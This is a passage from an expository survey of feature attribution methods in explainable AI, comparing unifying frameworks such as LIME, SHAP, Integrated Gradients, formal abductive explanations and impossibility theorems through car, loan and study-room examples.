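
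$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

where $\xi$ is a random alteration. The scores are the coefficients of $g^*$. A loss is valid only if its average is zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree throughout the neighbourhood.

Some methods, such as LIME, fit a linear function to the model's outputs, while others fit one to its gradients. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so the best match under squared error is the model's average gradient over the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is a tiny cloud of points around the input, this average is the ordinary gradient. A wider cloud gives SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. If the neighbourhood is the straight line from a zero baseline to the input, multiplying each average gradient by the feature's value gives Integrated Gradients.

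All five methods from the car example fit. The table uses the zero baseline where a method needs one, and adds SmoothGrad.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the fit matches | Scores for mass and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random shifts | Gradients | (1, 2) |
| SmoothGrad | Random shifts with standard deviation 0.5 | Gradients | (1.25, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | Mass and speed scaled down together | Gradients | (1/3, 2/3) |
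| Single-feature removal | One feature at a time set to zero | Changes in output | (1, 1) |
| LIME, without the penalty | Any features set to zero, with most weight near the input | Outputs | from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 1) |
| Shapley value | Any features set to zero, with Shapley's weights | Outputs | (1/2, 1/2) |

The framework covers eight methods. Han and colleagues list six others that don't fit it, including Grad-CAM, which builds heat maps from a network's internal activations.

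Their main theorem is a "no free lunch" result. It uses the distance between the model and the class of simple functions, defined as the worst loss of the best simple function:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs. Suppose that an explanation $g^*$ has a loss of at most $\epsilon$ everywhere in some neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}_1$ of $x_0$. Then there is always another neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}_2$ in which its maximum loss is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

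In the car example, if the mass is fixed at 1, the output is the square of the speed, $x_2^2$. The tangent at full speed, $2x_2 - 1$, approximates this well near full speed, but at a standstill it gives $-1$ when the true output is 0. Other straight lines fit better overall, but every straight line is off by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1.

The theorem holds because even the best simple function has a loss of $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ on some input, so $g^*$ must have at least that loss on some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input can serve as $\mathcal{Z}_2$. Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. They are right if an explanation is supposed to predict the model's outputs. But the theorem doesn't rule out an explanation that works well in every neighbourhood anyone cares about, since the bad input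 may never occur.

Their experiments show the practical consequence more clearly than the theorem does. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from World Health Organization data, explained 100 of its predictions, and altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. If a method ranks features well, altering these should barely change the prediction. LIME, the Shapley method, single-feature removal, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when the features were set to zero. The gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added. Each group did best on the test that resembled its own neighbourhood, so the choice of test largely determines which methods do best.

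To choose among methods, Han and colleagues propose a criterion called *model recovery*. If the model is a simple function, the explanation should return that function. Suppose a linear loan model adds 2 points for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns 50 thousand. The gradient for income is 2, the model's coefficient. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and single-feature removal all give 100, the coefficient times the income, so they fail the criterion. Han and colleagues note that a small change to the loss would fix this, and that for Integrated Gradients the change amounts to leaving out the multiplication by the input. The criterion rejects 100 because it defines success as recovering coefficients, but 100 is the correct answer for an applicant who asks how many points their income earned them.

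Han and colleagues object more strongly to methods that only switch features on and off. If a feature contributes $\sin(2\pi x)$ to the output, its contribution is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. A method that compares only those two values gives the feature a score of zero, although its contribution ranges from −1 to 1 between them. The type of data therefore restricts the settings in this framework. Han and colleagues recommend on-off methods for features with just two possible values and gradient-type methods for continuous ones. For features with several separate values, such as a number of children, they find none of the eight methods suitable.

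### Sharing out the terms of a series

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, take a third approach. They expand the model as a Taylor series around a baseline $b$, then sort the terms by the features that appear in them:

$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_i \psi(i) + \sum_{|S| > 1} J(S)$$

The *independent effect* $\psi(i)$ collects all the terms that contain only feature $i$. The *interaction effect* $J(S)$ collects all the terms that contain exactly the features in $S$. $J(S)$ provably equals the Harsanyi dividend from game theory, which is the weight that the group $S$ receives when a game is written as a sum of unanimity games. It can be calculated without derivatives, by adding and subtracting the model's outputs on masked inputs.

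An attribution method is then a rule for sharing out these effects:

$$a_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_{|S| > 1} w_{i,S}\,J(S)$$

Their example is a model that recognises study rooms. It adds 3 points for a book and another 2 if a book, a desk and a lamp are all present. In a room with all three, the Shapley value gives the book its own 3 points and a third of the 2-point interaction, or 3⅔. Single-feature removal gives the book 5, since both effects vanish without it. It also gives 2 each to the desk and the lamp, so the scores add up to 9 although the output is 5.

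For the car with a zero baseline, the whole series is one interaction term, $x_1x_2^2$, with the value 1. Single-feature removal gives all of it to each feature. The Shapley value splits it equally, and Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to the exponents, 1 and 2. With the baseline (0, 1), the series is

$$x_1 + 2x_1(x_2 - 1) + x_1(x_2 - 1)^2$$

and at $(1, 1)$ only the first term is not zero. That term belongs to mass alone, which is why these methods agreed in that column of the original table.

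Some other methods fit the scheme less well. To include Gradient × Input, Deng and colleagues have to treat the model as a linear function whose slopes are the gradients *at the input*. The true series for the car has no linear terms around a zero baseline, yet Gradient × Input gives (1, 2). The general formula has the right form, but it applies to a different function from the one the user wanted to explain.

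Deng and colleagues also checked seven of the fourteen methods numerically. On a small network that classified handwritten digits, scores calculated from the series differed from the methods' actual scores by less than 3%. This was a fairly easy test. They used a smooth network without ReLU units, kept only the first- and second-order terms, and made each baseline by adding random noise to the input instead of using a black image, which is more common. They left out the methods that pass scores back through a network layer by layer, because their results for those methods mainly describe single steps between layers.

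To choose among methods, they propose that a feature's independent effect should go entirely to that feature, and that an interaction effect should be divided in full among only the features involved. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both satisfy these principles, but so would any other division of the car's single term, including one that gave everything to speed. The principles closely resemble the dummy axiom and completeness and, like them, don't specify how to divide an interaction. They also rule out single-feature removal because it counts interactions more than once, even though that method suited the question about the car standing still.

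### Five choices and a checklist

Sarpong and Commey describe the whole field without reducing it to one formula. Each of their five choices goes with a question:

- **Value function:** What does it mean for a feature to be absent?
- **Reference:** What is the prediction compared with?
- **Path:** By what route does the calculation go from the baseline to the input?
- **Perturbation distribution:** Which altered inputs count as nearby?
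- **Conservation rule:** What quantity does the method pass back through the network, and how does it divide it?

The conservation rule covers the layer-by-layer methods that local function approximation leaves out. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for instance, distributes the network's output backward one layer at a time, keeping the total the same. The rule determines how much of each neuron's share goes to each of its inputs.

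Unlike the three choices in the removal framework, these five are not independent. Some don't apply to every method: the Shapley value has no path, and Integrated Gradients needs no value function. Others overlap, since replacing absent features with a baseline determines both the value function and the reference. The list is more useful as a reminder of what to ask about a method than as a classification of all possible methods.

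Sarpong and Commey infer from it that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share their value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. This is good advice against reading too much into a disagreement between, say, a gradient and a Shapley value, but it goes too far if taken literally. Two methods that shared every choice would be the same method, and could disagree only because of sampling error. Some disagreements between different methods are also informative. If Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give different scores with the same baseline, the model must contain an interaction, because both methods give the same scores on additive models.

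Their practical proposal is a checklist of ten things to report with any attribution:

1. the model and the output being explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display
3. the baseline
4. the value function or perturbation distribution
5. the path or sampling design
6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the approximation budget and random seeds
8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the scores change when the model's weights are randomised
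9. a measure of faithfulness or stability
10. the known failure modes that apply

If researchers followed the checklist, they would find that many apparent contradictions between studies come from differences in items 2 to 4. For example, scores for pixels can't be directly compared with scores for patches of an image. But the checklist only records researchers' choices and doesn't determine what they should be. Its first three items are grouped under specifying the question, but none of them covers what the user wants to find out.

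### Beyond input features

The same techniques appear outside feature attribution. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue for a single view of how to score a model's input features, training examples, and internal components such as neurons. In each case, a researcher can remove something and see what changes, use gradients, or fit a linear approximation. Data Shapley and Neuron Shapley apply Shapley's formula to training examples and to neurons. Datamodels are roughly a counterpart of LIME for training sets. They fit a linear function that predicts a model's output from the list of examples used to train it.

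Zhang and colleagues have shown that the three problems share their arithmetic, which helps researchers borrow methods and anticipate difficulties. For example, removing one feature at a time can miss a group of correlated features, since the others make up for the loss, and removing one training example at a time can miss a pair of duplicates for the same reason. But the shared arithmetic doesn't settle the hardest choice in feature attribution, which is what it means for a feature to be missing. Removing an example leaves a usable training set, even if retraining takes a lot of compute, but a model can't accept an image with a pixel removed, so the meaning of a missing pixel remains unclear.

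### Conflicting advice from the frameworks

These schemes are hard to rank by how much they cover, because they cover different sets of methods. Ordinary gradients fit local function approximation but not the removal framework, and Grad-CAM fits the Taylor scheme but not local function approximation. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), which presents the same removal framework, calls it "perhaps the broadest unifying theory yet". Deng and colleagues think that a system which unifies more methods is more likely to capture what is essential in attribution.

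A better argument for treating one of these schemes as the general theory, with the domain and the end-task as parameters, is that people have learned from them. The schemes show that changing LIME's weights takes it from single-feature removal to the Banzhaf value, which would have been hard to guess from the original papers. They also make it easier to predict which methods will do best on which tests. And some questions do fix all the settings, such as the one about standing still.

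However, a wrong setting, such as the wrong removal rule, is hard to notice because it gives a correct answer to a different question, with scores that look just as plausible. An engineer who puts the wrong force into Newton's second law can find the error by comparing the predicted motion with the actual motion.

The schemes conflict over how to choose a setting for a given task. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, although they allow that the shortcomings of the alternatives depend on the use. For the car, it gives (1/2, 1/2). Han and colleagues advise against on–off methods for continuous features such as mass and speed. One method they recommend, the gradient, gives (1, 2). Deng and colleagues accept the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, but their principles exclude (1, 2) because those scores add up to 3 and the effect to be shared out is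 only 1. Each group bases its standard on its own description of the problem, not on what the user wants to know. Success means recovering the coefficients if attribution is described as fitting a function, and having nothing left over if it is described as dividing a total.

For now, the schemes are closer to a shared notation than to a general theory. They could become one if somebody showed how to get from a task to the right settings, but even that might not be enough. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers a user who starts with a set of functions that the model might be, and examines how far an explanation narrows that set. Common explanations are uninformative if the user assumes little or nothing about the model, but they become informative if the user can assume that it is simple or robust. For example, a driver can use the car's gradient to predict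 the effect of a 1% cut in speed only if the function doesn't bend sharply within that 1%. The removal framework, local function approximation and the Taylor scheme don't include such assumptions about the model class among their settings.

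## Relevance as sufficiency, with a part set by the task

A general theory might still be possible if it determined only which features are relevant and left their exact scores to the task. Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2021) propose such a theory in *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*.

Afchar and colleagues start from two principles that they think all attribution methods share. The first is that responsibility depends on the task. Negative scores help find words that reverse the meaning of a product review, but they mean little for a recommender system whose data contain no meaningful negative interactions. The second is that scores must separate the features that contribute to a prediction from those that don't. Afchar and colleagues try to make this second principle precise enough to hold for every task.

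### When a set of features is enough

Their definition uses sufficiency. A prediction depends on a set of features $I$ if every input that agrees on those features has the same label:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } x'_I = x_I$$

The best explanation is the smallest set that passes this test. There may be more than one.

*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a talk by Marques-Silva (2026), includes a small decision tree with four abstract features that could represent a lender's model. If the loan is small, the model approves anyone who owns a home or has a steady job. If the loan is large, it approves anyone with savings. An applicant with savings and a steady job, but no home, asks for a small loan and is approved.

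The small loan and the job are together sufficient for this approval. The savings and the job are also sufficient, because an applicant with both gets a loan of either size. No single feature is sufficient, and neither set includes the lack of a home.

Afchar and colleagues derive two properties that any correct selection of features must have. First, if a set of features is sufficient for the prediction on one input, it is also sufficient for every other input that has the same values for those features. In the example, the loan size and the job must also be sufficient for everyone else who has a job and wants a small loan. Second, a sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are added.

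In the car example, neither mass nor speed is sufficient for the energy, so both contribute, but this core allows any division of the energy between them. Afchar and colleagues acknowledge that their definition can't distinguish $x_1 + x_2$ from $x_1x_2$ when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

### A threshold for what counts

Exact sufficiency is rare in real data, which contain noise and small effects. For a continuous output $Y$, Afchar and colleagues therefore measure how much $Y$ still varies once the features in $I$ are known. They work through the case

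$$Y = X_1 + aX_2, \qquad |a| < 1$$

where both features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Once $X_1$ is known, only the second term varies, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_1 = x_1) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} (at)^2\,dt = \frac{a^2}{3}$$

The user picks a threshold $\eta$, the largest variance they will tolerate. $X_1$ alone is sufficient if $a^2/3 \le \eta$, and $X_2$ is then irrelevant. With $a = 0.3$, $a^2/3$ is 0.03, so $X_2$ is irrelevant at a threshold of 0.05 but relevant at 0.01. If the threshold is above about 0.36, even the empty set is sufficient, and neither feature is relevant.

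The function alone doesn't determine which threshold the user should pick. A variance of 0.03 means a typical error of about 0.17, which may be harmless in one use of the prediction and dangerous in another.

The user also has to choose what to measure. For classification, Afchar and colleagues suggest either the probability of the most likely class or an entropy-based score over all the classes, which rises as uncertainty falls. The two measures can disagree. If one test result leaves a doctor with three possible diagnoses at 60%, 20% and 20%, and another leaves them at 55%, 45% and 0%, the first result is better by the probability of the most likely class, but the second has the higher entropy-based score (0.37 against 0.14) because it rules out a disease. Which result is more useful depends on whether the doctor has to act on one diagnosis now or can order more tests. For this sort of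 reason, Afchar and colleagues hold that there is no "one-relaxation-fits-all rule".

They do require every relaxation to agree with exact sufficiency when dependence is perfect and tolerance is zero. Noisy data never meet those conditions, so two people working with such data can both follow the theory and still disagree about whether a feature counts.

### Tests with known sufficient sets

To test existing methods, Afchar and colleagues built artificial tasks in which they knew the right answer. They placed labelled points so that each had exactly one smallest sufficient set, then blurred each point into a small cloud so that gradients would exist. They applied most methods to the best possible predictor for these data, so training errors couldn't affect the results. They built 1,000 tasks in which one feature was sufficient for each point, and 1,000 in which the set could have any size.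 The number of features ranged from 2 to 11, and they used 100 extra tasks to tune each method's threshold.

| Method | Right set, one feature | Right set, any size | Has the first property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities for every subset | 100% | 82% | 93% |
| Shapley value, averaging over matching inputs | 100% | 74% | 80% |
| Shapley value, absent features set to their averages | 23% | 16% | 24% |
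| Gradient | 34% | 27% | 62% |
| Integrated Gradients | 39% | 19% | 40% |
| LIME, two settings | 11% and 32% | 27% and 16% | 47% and 30% |

The two Shapley rows use the same formula with different value functions, and the gap between them is larger than most gaps between different formulas. Setting absent features to their averages produces inputs unlike any in the data, and the predictor's outputs on those inputs are a poor guide. The matching rule did badly in an earlier example, where it gave a high score to a feature that the model never used. It does well here because the right answer now depends on which features determine the label in the data.

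Many of the gradient's errors came from the threshold. When Afchar and colleagues specified that exactly one feature was sufficient, so that only each method's top-ranked feature counted, the gradient's accuracy rose from 34% to 88% and that of Integrated Gradients from 39% to 81%. Both methods usually ranked the right feature first, but their scores didn't show how many features to include.

The winning method scores each subset with the researchers' own measure, so its success is not independent evidence for their definition. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 with how often a method satisfied the first property. This result is more useful because researchers can check that property without knowing the right answers, so they could use it on real data. This check can only expose bad methods, though, because a method that always selects every feature satisfies the property perfectly.

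### Explanations that guarantee a prediction

Researchers in formal logic reached a similar definition in a different way. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features, with no unnecessary ones, whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such explanation. In the loan example, the abductive explanations are the same two sets as before, so the home is irrelevant and the other three features are relevant.

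Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) turn these sets into scores in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*. They define a feature's *formal feature attribution* as the share of abductive explanations that contain it. The job is in both explanations, so it scores 1. The loan size and the savings are each in one of the two, so each scores 1/2.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, keep the Shapley formula but change the value function to one that is 1 if a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. They call the results corrected SHAP scores. Here are both kinds of score for the loan, with ordinary SHAP scores that treat all 16 possible applicants as equally likely.

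| Feature | Formal feature attribution | Corrected SHAP | Ordinary SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loan | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/24 |
| No home | 0 | 0 | −1/12 |
| Savings | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Steady job | 1 | 2/3 | 7/24 |

The two logical methods necessarily agree about the zero, but they disagree about the rest. One makes the job twice as important as the savings, and the other makes it four times as important. There are further options. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) compares a rule that counts a feature's explanations with one that gives shorter explanations more weight. It proves that four axioms single out the second rule, but one of these axioms fixes what the scores must add up to, and the first rule satisfies a different version of it. So people who agree on sufficiency still have to choose among axioms.

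### The case against SHAP scores

In the ordinary SHAP column, the irrelevant home has a larger absolute score than the relevant loan size. Létoffé and colleagues give a starker example with two binary features. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −1/2 if $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$. For the input $(1, 1)$, the first feature guarantees the output and the second is irrelevant, yet the first gets a SHAP score of 0 and the second gets 1/4.

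SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of zero because it averages a gain and a loss that cancel. The average output over all four inputs is 3/4. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 1/4. Learning $x_2$ first raises it to 5/4, and learning $x_1$ then lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) contains a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that the problem also arises in continuous models, although relevance in those models depends on a tolerance that someone has to choose. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings in the many publications that rely on SHAP.

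Their examples are correct and give good reason not to read a SHAP score of zero as "this feature didn't matter". But they don't show that SHAP fails at its own task. The second feature in the example isn't a dummy, because it changes the output whenever $x_1 = 0$. It is irrelevant only to this one prediction. Taimeskhanov and Garreau found that a local version of the dummy axiom can conflict with completeness. The corrected scores avoid such a conflict because they always sum to 1, rather than to the prediction minus the average prediction. An applicant therefore can't learn from them how much a feature raised or lowered the output.

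In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) defend their definition of relevance by pointing out that it follows one logicians have studied since the 1990s. This shows that the definition is well understood, but not that it captures what users of SHAP want to know.

Comparisons on real datasets show how much the choice matters. Yu and colleagues trained boosted trees on 11 tabular datasets and compared the feature rankings from SHAP with those from formal feature attribution. Average rank correlations per dataset ranged from −0.39 to 0.27, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. LIME's correlations were similarly low. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from SHAP with those from their corrected scores, on an overlap scale from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation". That fits the handwritten digits, where the average overlap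 was 0, but not the small iris dataset, where it was 0.84. These figures measure how much the two definitions disagree. They count as errors in SHAP only if one already accepts sufficiency, and Yu and colleagues make their own conclusion conditional on accepting formal feature attribution as the correct measure.

### How close the two definitions are

The two groups mean nearly the same thing by sufficiency. An abductive explanation must hold for every possible input, whereas Afchar and colleagues consider only inputs that occur in the data. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a version that checks only a sample, and this version matches Afchar and colleagues' test when outputs must match exactly.

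But Afchar and colleagues keep only the smallest sufficient set, whereas the logicians keep every sufficient set that has no superfluous member. Suppose a model outputs 1 if $x_1$ is 1 or if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1. When all three features are 1, the smallest sufficient set is $\{1\}$, so only $x_1$ is relevant for Afchar and colleagues. The logicians also keep $\{2, 3\}$, so they count all three features as relevant.

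The two sides differ more once either tolerates exceptions, which is hard to avoid. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) describes a linear model in which any strict explanation needs 251 features, and shows that a set that preserves the prediction with probability 0.999999 can be arbitrarily smaller. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites this strictness as the reason for probabilistic definitions, which require only that the prediction stay the same with probability at least $\delta$. The user must then choose $\delta$ and a distribution for the other features, much as Afchar and colleagues require a threshold and a distribution.

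But the relaxed versions treat exceptions differently. Suppose 99% of applicants with a steady job get a loan, and the model rejects one who has a job. At a tolerance of 1%, the classification score from Afchar and colleagues makes the job sufficient for this applicant too, because the score depends only on how predictable the outcome is for people with jobs. The job would then "explain" a rejection even though it nearly always leads to approval. The probabilistic version from logic compares other outcomes with this applicant's own, so the job is not sufficient for the rejection. But it is sufficient for the approved applicants with jobs, which violates the first property from Afchar and colleagues. The conflict disappears when the tolerance is zero, so it belongs to the part of the theory that someone has to settle for each task.

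### The price of a guarantee

Proving that a set is sufficient can take a lot of computation. According to Marques-Silva, there are fast algorithms for finding one explanation of a decision tree or a naive Bayes classifier. The problem is hard in theory but manageable in practice for random forests and boosted trees, and methods for neural networks scale only to some extent. Scores are even harder to compute, since they may require all the explanations. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) prove in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that computing formal feature attribution remains intractable in general, even with a complete list of the minimal changes that would alter the prediction. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey had no exact scores for 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, so they used the result of a two-hour run as their reference. SHAP and LIME took less than a second per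 image.

A better algorithm won't remove this difficulty in general. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple classes of classifier. Computing a score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features would also tell us which features are relevant, so no such score can be computed in polynomial time for those classes unless P = NP. The same definition may apply to every model, but whether anyone can use it depends on the model class.

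Checking only a sample is much faster. But if no two rows of a table share a value in any column, each feature is sufficient on its own by default, because no other row has the same value, and all the features get the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem when a little noise in the diabetes data made ten SHAP scores identical. Marques-Silva allows conditions other than exact equality, so a range of ages could replace a single age, but then someone has to choose the width of the range.

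### Other questions about the same loan

A second applicant for a small loan has a home and a job but no savings. The loan size together with either the home or the job is sufficient for approval, so the home and the job each get a formal score of 1/2. But if this applicant is thinking of quitting the job, the useful score for the job is 0, because the loan would still be approved with the home alone. Single-feature removal gives the same score. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats necessity as a separate kind of importance for this reason.

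Logicians also study a version of necessity, the *contrastive explanation*, which is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if their values changed. For the second applicant, one such set is the home and the job together, and another is the loan size alone. A feature belongs to some contrastive explanation exactly when it belongs to some abductive one. So the same features are relevant to "why?" and "why not?", which supports the idea of a common core, although the sizes of the scores differ.

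Some questions fall outside this core. The first applicant might ask what counted against them. Ordinary SHAP gives the lack of a home a negative score because, averaged over possible applicants, it makes approval less likely. Formal feature attribution gives it zero and can never give a negative score. Similarly, knowing that mass and speed are both relevant doesn't help a driver decide which to cut.

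As with the age-matched baseline, a zero for one applicant isn't enough to clear the model in an audit. Home ownership is irrelevant to the first applicant's approval, but it decides the outcome for anyone who wants a small loan and has no job. An auditor would have to show that home ownership is irrelevant for every possible applicant, which is the same as showing that the model ignores it.

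## Proofs of what no general method can do

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for one large family of methods, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, attribution scores can't guarantee an answer about how a model behaves close to a single input. An auditor therefore can't rely on these scores alone to show that a model ignores home ownership, which is a much broader question. Other groups have proved limits on what users can learn from explanations, on advice about how to change a decision, and on rankings of correlated features. How much these results matter for a general theory depends on the assumptions behind each proof.

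### End-tasks as hypothesis tests

Suppose an applicant earns 50 thousand dollars a year and asks whether earning a bit more would improve their credit score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat such an end-task as a choice between two hypotheses about the model. The null hypothesis is that, with everything else fixed, the output is higher on average when income is slightly above 50 thousand dollars than when it is slightly below, and the alternative is that it isn't. For the watermark on the X-ray, the null hypothesis is that small changes to its pixels do not change the output, and the alternative is that some small change moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$.

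These are deliberately easy versions of both tasks. Someone who can't tell whether more income helps can't work out how much more to earn. The watermark task also excludes models whose response is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the user only has to separate clear cases.

The user sees the scores and nothing else about the model. They then apply some rule $h$, which turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. One such rule is to reject it whenever the score for income is negative. If $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models that satisfy the null hypothesis and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those that satisfy the alternative, two numbers measure how good the rule is:

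$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big], \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all the models for which it is true, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all the models for which the alternative is true. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. In the theorem, "random guessing" means ignoring the model and rejecting with a fixed probability $\tau$, which gives a specificity of $1-\tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, so the two add up to 1.

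Bilodeau and colleagues defend the worst-case standard, which may look harsh, by pointing out that ordinary statistical tests meet it too. At a significance level of 5%, the chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis is at most 5% under every distribution that the hypothesis allows.

### Two models with the same scores

The theorem is that for any complete and linear attribution method and any rule $h$,

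$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h)$$

so no rule based on the scores can beat guessing. "Linear" has a weaker meaning here than in the usual axiom. It applies only to additive models, where it requires each feature to get the score it would get if its own term were the whole model. Together with completeness, this fixes the score of income in an additive model as its contribution at the applicant's value minus its average contribution over the baseline.

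The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the model class contains models that show the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

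In a small version of the construction, two additive credit models differ only in the points they give for income. Points change linearly between the values shown. The baseline income is 30 thousand, and the applicant wants to know about incomes between 45 and 55 thousand.

| Income (thousands) | 30 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in model A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Points in model B | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

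Near an income of 50, more income helps in model A and hurts in model B. Both models give 10 points at incomes of 30 and 50, so every complete and linear method gives income a score of zero in both. The other features have the same terms in both models, so their scores are also the same. The user can't distinguish the models from these scores and must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability $p$ in each case. They are right about A with probability $1-p$ and right about B with probability $p$, so specificity and sensitivity can't add up to more than 1.

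The argument also works for scores other than zero. If both models gave 3 points at 30, both scores would be 7. The general proof adjusts a slope outside the neighbourhood until the average over the baseline has the required value, so for every local behaviour and every score there is a model with both. The models don't have to be extreme, because the theorem still holds with a limit on how steep they can be.

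Unlike Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, this result places the failure in the very neighbourhood the user asked about.

However, the zero in the example is correct as a comparison with the baseline, because an income of 50 earns as many points as an income of 30, but the applicant wanted to know something else. With a baseline of 45, which the first assumption excludes, income would score 5 in model A and −5 in model B, and the sign would show whether a drop to 45 would lower the applicant's points. Restricting the class of models also avoids the impossibility result. If the user knows that the model is linear, they can work out its slope from the scores for income.

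The theorem also excludes features with only two values. One of the paper's own examples has such features. It is an analysis of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' relative risk of death. A criterion either applies or doesn't, so it has no neighbourhood of nearby values. The inference could still fail, because gains and losses can cancel in a Shapley value. The proof also covers only the common version of SHAP, which fills in absent features without regard to the ones present. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the matching-examples version but leave it to future work.

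### Polynomials and very local questions

The proof provides uncountably many bad pairs of models but doesn't show how often training produces one. To study frequency, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models $ax^n - x$ for a fixed $n \ge 2$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. These models are far too simple to satisfy the theorem's second assumption. If the average of $X^n$ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1, the sign of any complete and linear score at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the derivative at least a quarter of the time.

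For $n = 2$ and a baseline split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the score is $0.36a - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds 2.8. The derivative is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5. In about 31% of models, $a$ lies between these two thresholds and the score has the wrong sign.

The proof also assumes that the baseline averages zero, a condition missing from the statement. If the baseline is instead the single point 0.8, the score becomes $0.36a - 0.2$, and its sign is wrong for only about 2% of models. So even the simple case shows more about using a distant baseline for a local question than about completeness and linearity.

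The gradient needs no baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues state that it answers sufficiently local questions perfectly. Their example is whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by more than $\delta\varepsilon$, or by at most half that. Over a short enough distance, the output changes by almost exactly the slope times the distance, so the slope is enough to distinguish the two cases. Complete and linear methods can still fail on this question however small $\delta$ is, because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline.

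The proof chooses a short enough $\delta$ for one model, but the statement uses the same $\delta$ for every differentiable model, which can't be right. For any fixed $\delta$, some smooth function is flat at the input and climbs steeply just beside it. Its gradient there is zero, just as it is for a constant function. The claim does hold if the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, in which case any $\delta$ up to $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$ works. The gradient's advantage therefore also depends on knowing something about the model.

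### Asking the model directly

A user who can run the model doesn't have to infer its behaviour from scores. They can change the feature and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many such queries it takes to detect whether a model responds to small changes in $p$ features, if they know that its steepness is at most $L$. The method is to try $n$ random changes of size up to $\delta$ and report a response if the output ever rises. A model with no response never triggers a false alarm, so the specificity is 1. The sensitivity is

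$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n$$

If the output rises by $\varepsilon$ at some point, the limit on steepness keeps it raised everywhere within $\varepsilon/L$ of that point. This region is a cube with sides of $2\varepsilon/L$, and the formula gives the chance that at least one query lands in it.

Their example has ten watermark pixels that can each change by 5%, an output change of 1%, and $L = 1$. They estimate that a sensitivity of over 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries, but their formula gives 88% for 20,000 queries and reaches 90% at about 22,000. For one pixel, five queries are enough.

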